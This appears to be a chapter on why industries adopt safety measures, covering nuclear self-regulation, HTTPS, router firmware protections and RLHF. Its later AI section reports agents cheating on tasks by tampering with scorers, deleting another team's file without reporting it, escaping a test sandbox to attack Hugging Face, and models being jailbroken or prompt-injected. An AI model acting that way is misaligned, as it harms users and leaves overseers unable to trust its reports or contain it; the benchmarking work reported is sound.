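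INPO's task was easier in some ways. It has at most a few dozen members, and when it began, government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees credits the organization with transforming nuclear safety, but he also stresses the role of the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

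The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rees's book is a detailed case study, and much of the other praise comes from the industry. INPO's leaders told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed safety and performance, as World Nuclear News reports in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but INPO is only one possible cause. Jeff Place, who works for INPO, gives the companies most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

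Researchers cannot repeat the chemical industry studies for nuclear power, because every American nuclear company belongs to INPO and there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem as a reason for studying Responsible Care, which only part of the chemical industry joined. Researchers therefore have better data on Responsible Care, the weaker programme. INPO's sanctions are a plausible reason for its success, but no study has separated their effect from the effects of the regulator or the companies' own efforts after Three Mile Island.

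An industry body that companies cannot realistically leave also has considerable power over newcomers. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little interest in new competitors, and that INPO pursues safety without regard to cost. Even INPO's supporters do not present it as a replacement for regulation. The commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman wanted any such body to work alongside strong federal regulation. James Ellis, who led INPO at the time, has described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

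## Web encryption and memory protections in software

A website can hardly do business unless it works in the main browsers, just as an American nuclear operator can hardly do business without belonging to INPO. Browser makers used this power to spread web encryption. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Makers of home routers and similar devices had free protections that could make their software harder to hack, but a study of about 15 years of their products found no manufacturer that was steadily improving.

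### What a certificate does

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone on the network between the user and the site can read or alter the page. HTTPS, which the browser company Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s, encrypts the connection. But encryption doesn't help if the browser is connected to an attacker posing as the site, so the site also has to prove its identity.

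An encrypted website uses a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. The authority signs the file, and browsers accept signatures only from authorities they trust.

A site's owner gains little from encrypting it, because the passwords and privacy at risk are usually those of visitors, who may never learn which site exposed them. In the threshold model, the owner's share of the harm, s, is low, so even a modest cost can deter the owner.

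*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest paid certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one web address. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. This became a problem when Heartbleed, a serious software flaw, forced many sites to cancel theirs.

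The work of setting up a certificate could be a bigger obstacle than its price. The site's operator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the address, sometimes wait for days, and then set up the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and that about 13% had faults that locked some visitors out.

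Site operators had to repeat all this every year or so, when the certificate expired. They let about 20% of certificates lapse, and visitors then saw a browser warning. Browsers did not yet warn about sites that had never used encryption, so an owner who tried HTTPS and forgot to renew could lose more customers than one who never adopted it.

### A free and automatic authority

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public on 3 December 2015, issues free certificates automatically. It grew out of two separate projects. A team at the University of Michigan and the digital rights group EFF was designing a way to automate certificates, while a team at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was planning a free certificate authority. The teams joined forces in 2013 and founded a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run Let's Encrypt.

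The automation depends on a protocol called ACME, which works roughly as follows.

1. A program on the website's server contacts the authority and asks for a certificate for, say, example.com.
2. The authority replies with a random string of characters.
3. The program puts the string in a file at an agreed location on the site.
4. The authority fetches the file. Only someone who controls the site should be able to put it there, so finding it is taken as proof of control.
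5. The authority issues the certificate, the program installs it, and the process repeats before the certificate expires.

Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, partly to push operators to automate renewal. Only 2.9% of its renewals come after the old certificate has expired. By 2019, the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, had adopted a revised version of ACME, the protocol Let's Encrypt uses to automate issuing and renewing certificates, so other certificate authorities can use it.

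Automation has had its own security problems. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the protocol's other methods of proving control was unsafe where many customers shared a server. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it.

Aas and colleagues, who include the service's founders, argue that a certificate authority has to be automated to be free. ISRG spent only about $3m in 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates. Free certificates also make automation more useful, since a renewal can't fail because of an expired credit card.

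The certificates' compatibility with existing browsers mattered just as much. Browser makers can take years to get a new certificate authority onto most people's devices, so Let's Encrypt arranged for IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, to vouch for it. DANE, an earlier free scheme published in 2012, required browsers to change before sites could benefit, and browser makers had no reason to change while so few sites used it. In 2019 no major browser supported it.

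Many site owners never had to decide whether to use Let's Encrypt. By 2019, about 200 hosting companies, which run websites for their customers, had built it into their services. Aas and colleagues found that about half of the addresses with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies offer their customers. Hosting companies played a role similar to that of stability control suppliers, because one company's decision could cover millions of sites.

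*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) found that HTTPS adoption differed widely between hosting companies. The researchers tested a million of the most visited websites in August 2017. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 and 45% of the rest. Among these less popular sites, it worked on 81% of those hosted by Cloudflare, which turned on encryption automatically and for free, and 24% of those hosted by GoDaddy, which charged extra for it on some plans and left it out of others. It worked on 25% of self-hosted sites.

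Owners who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare, so the default setting may not explain all of the difference. But a convenient tool alone seemed to do little to increase HTTPS use. Let's Encrypt's supporters provided a program that could set up HTTPS with a single command on certain kinds of server software, yet Mirian and colleagues found practically no link between having compatible software and using HTTPS.

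### Pressure from search engines and browsers

Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results, though it described this as "a very lightweight signal" (quoted in Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). Browser makers also began to limit some new features to encrypted sites. One example is service workers, scripts that can keep a site working when the user is offline.

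In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users who were about to enter a password or credit card number on an unencrypted page. From 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes the label's weaknesses. Users often overlook it, and it appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. It never appears when an unencrypted address immediately redirects to an encrypted one, although an attacker can still intercept that first step.

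Stronger protection was available, but few users turned it on. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million people had ever enabled Firefox's version, and that a third of them switched it off again.

Google therefore decided to make the stronger protection the default in Chrome. It announced the change in October 2025, began with the more than one billion people who use Chrome's enhanced protection mode, and had extended it to all users by 21 October 2026. Chrome now asks for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site, though users can turn these warnings off.

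To limit how often people see the prompt, Chrome asks on the first visit to an insecure site and doesn't ask again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week. Google says that no other browser yet does this by default for everyone.

Browser makers can also put pressure on certificate authorities. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type. The change is part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that depend on such a key have a little over three months from the announcement to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

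### How much of the web is encrypted

The measured share of web browsing that is encrypted depends on what researchers count. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who read the same nine unencrypted pages, which they found through an encrypted search page. The first person opens every result in a new tab, so one in ten of their page loads is encrypted. The second returns to the search page between results, so half are encrypted.

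The table shows a trend rather than one consistent series. Most of the figures come from Chrome, but ISRG (2019) gives a worldwide figure, and TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which counts individual requests instead of page loads.

| Date | Encrypted share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
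| February 2017 | 63% in the US, 56% in Germany, 36% in Japan | Page loads in Chrome on Windows | Felt and colleagues |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Page loads in Chrome | Aas and colleagues |
| 2019 | Over 80%, up from 39% four years earlier | Page loads worldwide | ISRG |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Page loads in Chrome, rough range | Thompson and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 95% on Windows, 84% on Linux | Page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
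| October 2025 | 98% on Windows, nearly 97% on Linux, over 99% on Android and Mac | The same, public sites only | Thompson and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 98.6%, up from 98.0% a year earlier | Requests by people, not bots | TechnologyChecker |

### Cheaper certificates or browser pressure?

Free certificates arrived at the end of 2015 and browser makers stepped up their pressure from 2017, so the two overlapped for most of the period. Kerschbaumer and colleagues credit both without trying to separate their effects. Felt and colleagues suggest that popular sites responded to public demand and wanted the features that browsers reserved for encrypted sites, while small sites benefited from Let's Encrypt and from publishing platforms that had added HTTPS. Their explanation is an untested judgement by experts who were themselves promoting encryption.

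In March 2017, Let's Encrypt's certificates protected 0.44% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Most desktop browsing was already encrypted by then, and the encrypted share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016 alone. Free certificates can't have directly caused much of that rise, and the password warnings can't have either, because they came later.

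By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined, but most of them belonged to sites with few visitors. In September 2019, it still accounted for only 3.7% of secure connections in the test version of Firefox.

Even these numbers overstate what free certificates added, because some sites had switched from a paid certificate. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that remained popular from 2015 to 2019, and 75% of those using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another authority. The number of tracked sites without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of almost 42,000. Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the tracked sites at the end, so at least 11,500 of the newly encrypted ones were using another authority. Competition from Let's Encrypt probably did not make paid certificates more attractive, since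 the largest authorities' list prices stayed the same or went up.

A government order could work faster than free certificates or browser pressure. The White House required federal agencies to encrypt their websites, and by January 2017 they were ahead of the private sector, according to 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving HTTPS* (2017). The order is the most likely reason, since the same free certificates and browsers were available to both groups. However, agencies also have more technical staff than most small sites, which may explain part of the lead, and 18F was itself part of the government.

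Differences between countries are harder to explain. In South Korea, only 29% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted in February 2017, less than half the American share, although free certificates and the same browsers were available in both countries. Felt and colleagues could not tell whether the reasons were cultural, technical or legal.

The effects of cheap certificates and browser pressure may also be impossible to separate completely, because the pressure depended on the certificates. If Chrome had put a warning in front of every unencrypted site in 2015, it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads and penalised many small sites that had no easy way to comply. Thompson and colleagues explain that widespread encryption made the new warnings practical.

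Chrome still doesn't warn by default about private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many people use to reach their router's settings. No single person owns such an address, so a certificate authority has nobody to issue a certificate to. In the threshold model, Let's Encrypt made encryption cheaper to adopt, which let browser makers put more pressure on sites that went without it.

Certificates are still free and Chrome still labels unencrypted pages "Not secure", but the encrypted share of web traffic has barely changed since about 2020, and the last few per cent remains unencrypted. Google contacted the companies responsible for most of this remaining traffic and found that many could switch fairly easily but had never given it any attention. Many used unencrypted addresses only to forward people to an encrypted page, so their visitors never saw the label.

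### Protections that a compiler can add

Much router software is written in C or similar languages, which leave the programmer to manage memory safely. A program might set aside space for a 20-character password and fail to check the length of what the user types. A longer entry then spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can take control of the device.

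A compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a program that can run, can make such mistakes harder to exploit.

- A stack canary is a random number that the program stores near the address and checks before using it, so that the program shuts down if an overflow has changed the number.
- Non-executable memory is memory that the processor treats as data only, so it refuses to run any instructions that an attacker has put there.
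- Address randomisation loads parts of the program at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know which address to jump to.

None of these protections fixes the original mistake, and the last two need support from the operating system. But they add little overhead, and the free compiler GCC has supported all three since 2005. A leak of hacking tools aimed at company firewalls, including some in very sensitive places, prompted Wetzels (2017) to check 36 operating systems for such devices. None of the tools had to get around any protection of this kind.

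### Fifteen years of router firmware

In 2019 the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (Cyber-ITL), an American research group, published a study of firmware, the software that manufacturers build into devices, going back about 15 years. The study covered products for homes, businesses and governments from manufacturers including Asus, Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Ubiquiti, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*.

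Cyber-ITL examined the finished firmware to see which protections were present, scored it, and compared the scores from one version to the next. It did not search for specific flaws or ask for the source code. A poor score means a programming mistake is more likely to be dangerous, but it doesn't prove that anyone can break into the device.

No manufacturer showed a positive trend, and updates were more likely to remove protections than to add them. TechRadar's *Firmware security has barely improved over last decade* reports 299 changes for the better and 360 for the worse. Because these totals are close, and one change in a shared component could affect many products at once, the study is stronger evidence of a lack of progress than of decline. Almost all recent router firmware from Linksys and Netgear did have a non-executable stack, although it lacked canaries and address randomisation.

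Manufacturers may not have known they were removing protections. In Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward*, Cyber-ITL's lead engineer, Parker Thompson, suggests that a team might add outside code, find that it doesn't work with a protection switched on, and switch the protection off. The product then works normally, and nobody notices the missing protection because companies don't routinely test for it.

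A technical obstacle also limited protection on some devices. MIPS, the most common processor type in the study, had the weakest protection on average. Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* explains that address randomisation and non-executable memory did not work properly on MIPS devices running Linux, even when developers turned them on. This is partly an innovation problem that an individual router company could hardly solve except by switching processors, but it doesn't explain the missing canaries.

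### Why device makers left them out

Shoppers can compare routers by price and speed, but they can't see whether the firmware has a stack canary. A manufacturer that adds one gains no sales, so R in the threshold model is close to zero. Much of the damage is also external harm, because attackers use hijacked routers to attack other people. The owner may notice nothing and so has little reason to complain to the manufacturer.

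Even a small cost is then enough to prevent adoption. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company sells a million routers, and that protecting them would take $200,000 of engineers' time and prevent $5m of damage. If the company bears 1% of that damage, the protections would save it only $50,000, so it does better to leave them out, even at 20 cents per router. Terwilliger (2025), in *Building Resilient IoT Devices*, reports that product managers often resist such measures.

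The company would spend the $200,000 if it stood to lose $1m in profit because a gatekeeper, such as a large retailer or internet provider, refused to sell unprotected routers. Cyber-ITL has shown that an outsider can check the firmware directly, so the gatekeeper would not have to rely on the company's word. A browser has to check a site's certificate to make a secure connection, whereas a router works just as well for its owner without a canary. Retailers and internet providers could have demanded the protections, but Cyber-ITL's results suggest that any who did had little influence.

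Manufacturers might also get the protections without choosing them, as the customers of many hosting companies did with HTTPS. Cyber-ITL found identical pieces of software in many products. Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019) quotes its suggestion that developers could therefore fix some weaknesses in one place, such as Buildroot, a free tool for assembling firmware. Volunteers could make that change themselves, but it would reach a device only when the manufacturer rebuilt the firmware and the owner installed the update.

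### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes security a legal requirement for connected products. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is for sale in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, and it takes effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report serious security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. These requirements also apply to products that were already on the market.

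The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess the security risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also limit the damage from attacks with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". Canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation are such techniques, but the Act names none of them, so a manufacturer could argue that one of them is not appropriate for its device.

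The Act lists routers as important products, which face stricter checks. A manufacturer may assess its own router only if the manufacturer follows EU-approved technical standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the invented example, even a small chance of such a fine would justify spending $200,000. Regulators could also test firmware as Cyber-ITL did, which is easier than judging whether a chemical company's hazard study was thorough.

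The main requirements do not cover devices put on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless the manufacturer later makes substantial changes to them. Many unprotected routers will therefore remain in use until their owners replace them.

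## Training AI models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people like. Its inventors saw it partly as a safety method. AI developers were much quicker to adopt it than router makers were to add free protections, because customers noticed the difference RLHF made at once but couldn't see the router protections. No law required RLHF, yet within two years of OpenAI showing how much people preferred the results, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba had all used it. This mainly spread the ability to follow instructions. Companies' models still differ widely in how well they refuse dangerous requests under attack and how safely they behave when working on their own.

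### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't teach it to be helpful. If someone asks for a lentil soup recipe, it may continue with more requests for recipes, because the text of a forum page might continue that way. OpenAI used human feedback to correct this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's three steps.

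1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each request and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI then trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

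If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

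The third step doesn't simply aim for the highest score. It increases

r − β × ln(p / p₀)

where r is the answer's score, p is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and p₀ is the probability before the third step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its size. With an invented β of 0.5, an answer that has become 20 times as likely carries a penalty of 1.5 points. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well without being good.

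The method dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. About 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. OpenAI also described a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

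### Why it spread without a rule

InstructGPT's main result was commercially striking. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

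AI researchers call the extra cost, delay or lost performance from making a system safe its alignment tax. InstructGPT had a small alignment tax at first, doing worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that training on human feedback made its small models less capable, while its larger ones did as well as before or better. The tax was therefore low or even negative for a company selling a large model.

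In the threshold model, the gain in sales, R, was large enough to cover the cost of using the method, c, even without counting the harm prevented. OpenAI had published the procedure, so developers paid no licence fee. Anthropic described its version in April 2022, and DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback that September. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. Two months later, Alibaba reported using the method for its Qwen models.

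The cost also fell, as it did with stability control. Firms such as Scale AI supplied contractors to many developers. In late 2022 Anthropic used an AI model instead of people to make some of the comparisons. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a technique that needs no separate reward model.

But RLHF trains a model to do whatever the raters reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and when explicitly asked for abusive text, the finished model produced more toxic output than GPT-3. A company can therefore adopt RLHF in full and still have a model that helps with dangerous requests. Training the model to refuse such requests does less for sales than training it to be helpful, because the victim of a fraud is rarely the customer who asked for help with it, and a model that refuses too much annoys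 people with innocent questions.

### Refusing requests under attack

Nearly all developers now train their models to refuse openly dangerous requests. The models differ more in how well they resist jailbreaking, in which someone disguises the request or adds text designed to get around the refusal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a summary of test scores from late 2025, the models had similar scores on plain requests but widely different scores on a harder test.

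| Model | Plain requests (SimpleSafetyTests) | Harder test (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The best possible score is 1. A buyer who tried a few obviously dangerous questions would have noticed hardly any difference between these models.

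More recent tests still find a large gap. The research organisation FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attacks, and used it to estimate the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken this way for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that other developers already use in their products. If that standard is enough to close the gap, the weaker companies can catch up without inventing new defences.

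On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five tests of this kind. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, but a model that refused everything would score badly. One of the five tests applies common jailbreaking techniques. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

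Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters that block dangerous questions before or after the model sees them. It runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, on its own machines without filters. This is a realistic test of what a determined person could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filter. But a gap between the two types doesn't show that one developer trained its model less carefully than another, since the filters could account for it.

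Open-weight models also differ widely from one another in how often they comply with dangerous requests. On 3 December the testing platform Arena published results for 15 of them working as agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as discuss them. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy, and gave each request to every model five times in an environment with no internet connection. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

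Repeating a request made compliance more likely. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests. If each try had had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently and comply with others. Models also complied more often when they began by using a tool (26.9% of runs) than when they began by writing a reply (2.1%). A developer that trained its model to refuse in conversation may not have trained it to stop before using a tool.

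Nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Outside tests are therefore often the only evidence available on these models.

### Acting safely as an agent

An agent can also do damage when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day as the Safety Index. The tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking. Each agent gets an ordinary task and a chance to cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

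| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Most of these figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). They are imprecise because they are based on so few scenarios. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

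The two worst models are closed, so open weights aren't the main reason for a bad score. Google's scores vary widely, and its newer Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 likewise cheated much less than Claude Opus 5. A company's position on this test can change with its next model, whereas a carmaker took years to redesign its cheapest cars.

The leading company also varies by test. Gray Swan also measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to these attacks, while attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, more than 4,500 people tried to break 26 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra,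 the most resistant model, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and six for Nemotron.

The companies at the top of the table have not solved the problem. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to five leading models, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The robot hand of 2017 did something similar on a small scale. Training a model to score well also rewards it for fooling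 the scorer, so part of the remaining difficulty is that new techniques still have to be invented.

Customers benefit directly from agents that don't delete their files, so competition might reduce cheating faster than it reduces the help models give fraudsters. Public rankings should strengthen that competitive pressure, as crash ratings did for carmakers. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers. Both Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis work with Nvidia, whose models they rank.

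### Whether the method did more for sales than for safety

RLHF made chatbots worth paying for. Some people who worry about AI think the method did more harm than good, because it brought money and talent into the industry, which will make dangerous systems arrive sooner, and did little to reduce the dangers.

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, that he thought RLHF had only a small effect on the speed of AI progress. He argued that training on good examples alone worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that as feedback training became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it for commercial reasons. He thought holding it back would have hidden what existing models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. He also saw RLHF as groundwork for more ambitious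 ways of supervising AI, which need a working version of the simple method first. But he warned against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published the essay, disagreed. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, and that developers would have found it much harder to make a chatbot so well behaved from written examples alone. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things.

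InstructGPT's results give each of them some support. People preferred a model trained only to imitate good answers over plain GPT-3, and they preferred the model also trained on feedback over both. Christiano's point that others would soon have developed the method is plausible, given how fast it spread, but it also means his research deserves less credit for making models safer. The remaining credit is mostly for laying the groundwork for later methods, and the value of that groundwork depends on whether those methods succeed.

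### Whether careful companies fall behind

A different objection applies to safety methods that do have drawbacks for the developers who use them. The online essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely if only careful companies use the results. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

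1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, careful companies adopt more new safety methods than reckless ones do.

Each new safety method slows the careful companies a little more. Investors move to the faster companies, whose AI helps them build the next generation, and their lead grows until the careful companies no longer matter. With less safety research, the careful companies would stay close enough to win. The essay favors strong safety research together with rules that bind everyone.

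As an invented example, suppose a reckless company's capabilities multiply by 2.2 each year, while a careful company's multiply by only 2.0 because testing takes time. After three years the reckless company is a third ahead. If cheaper methods let the careful company reach 2.18, the gap after three years is less than 3%. So the conclusion depends heavily on the second premise, which the essay calls perhaps its weakest. It also acknowledges that businesses may prefer safer suppliers, that reckless companies may suffer setbacks, and that the leading companies had similar capabilities when the essay was published, despite their differences on safety.

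Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a counterexample to the general claim that safety techniques slow only the developers who care about safety. Both careful and less careful companies adopted it, and a company that refused would have had a worse product. A technique that pays for itself will spread, though it may speed up the whole industry. The worry about slowing only careful developers is more serious for expensive measures, such as long safety tests or a delayed release, than for anything that customers like.

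One answer is to reduce how much usefulness developers lose by adopting safety methods. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Researchers can help by finding methods that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or by persuading the developer to give up more. This works best when the people pressing for safety understand the risks and can choose the measures, such as valuable employees who could threaten to quit.

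Low cost matters less when regulators or the public apply the pressure, because the company will do whatever satisfies them. It may then choose an expensive measure that outsiders can understand and check over a cheap one that they can't. Redwood Research therefore recommends methods that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying. In its essay, it places less hope than before in a few insiders adding cheap safeguards, and more in pushing companies to accept larger costs.

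### Races in game theory

Game theorists have studied when competitors would choose safety without a rule requiring it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models companies that race to a prize and either take precautions or skip them. Companies that take precautions pay a small cost and need 100 rounds to finish. Those that skip them go faster but may cause a disaster and lose everything they gained.

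The table uses the paper's prize of 10,000, a careless company that is 1.5 times as fast, and a 50% chance of disaster. It shows the average prize per round and leaves out the much smaller costs and earnings along the way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company earns | 50 | 0 |
| Careless company earns | 75 | 37.5 |

In the model, a company earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, yet two careful companies earn 50 each and two careless ones only 37.5. At this speed, the model predicts that carelessness will win when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safety. Above that range, companies choose safety anyway, and below it, everyone in the model is better off with speed.

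These results assume that every company competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues then ran simulations in which companies compete only with those they are linked to. Giving each company four neighbours made almost no difference. Careless behaviour became much less common when a few companies had many links and most had few, a pattern called a scale-free network. The usual explanation in this kind of model is imitation. A well-connected careless company is soon surrounded by companies that copy its carelessness, and it earns less, while a well-connected careful one gains careful neighbours and does better. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a government might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few companies.

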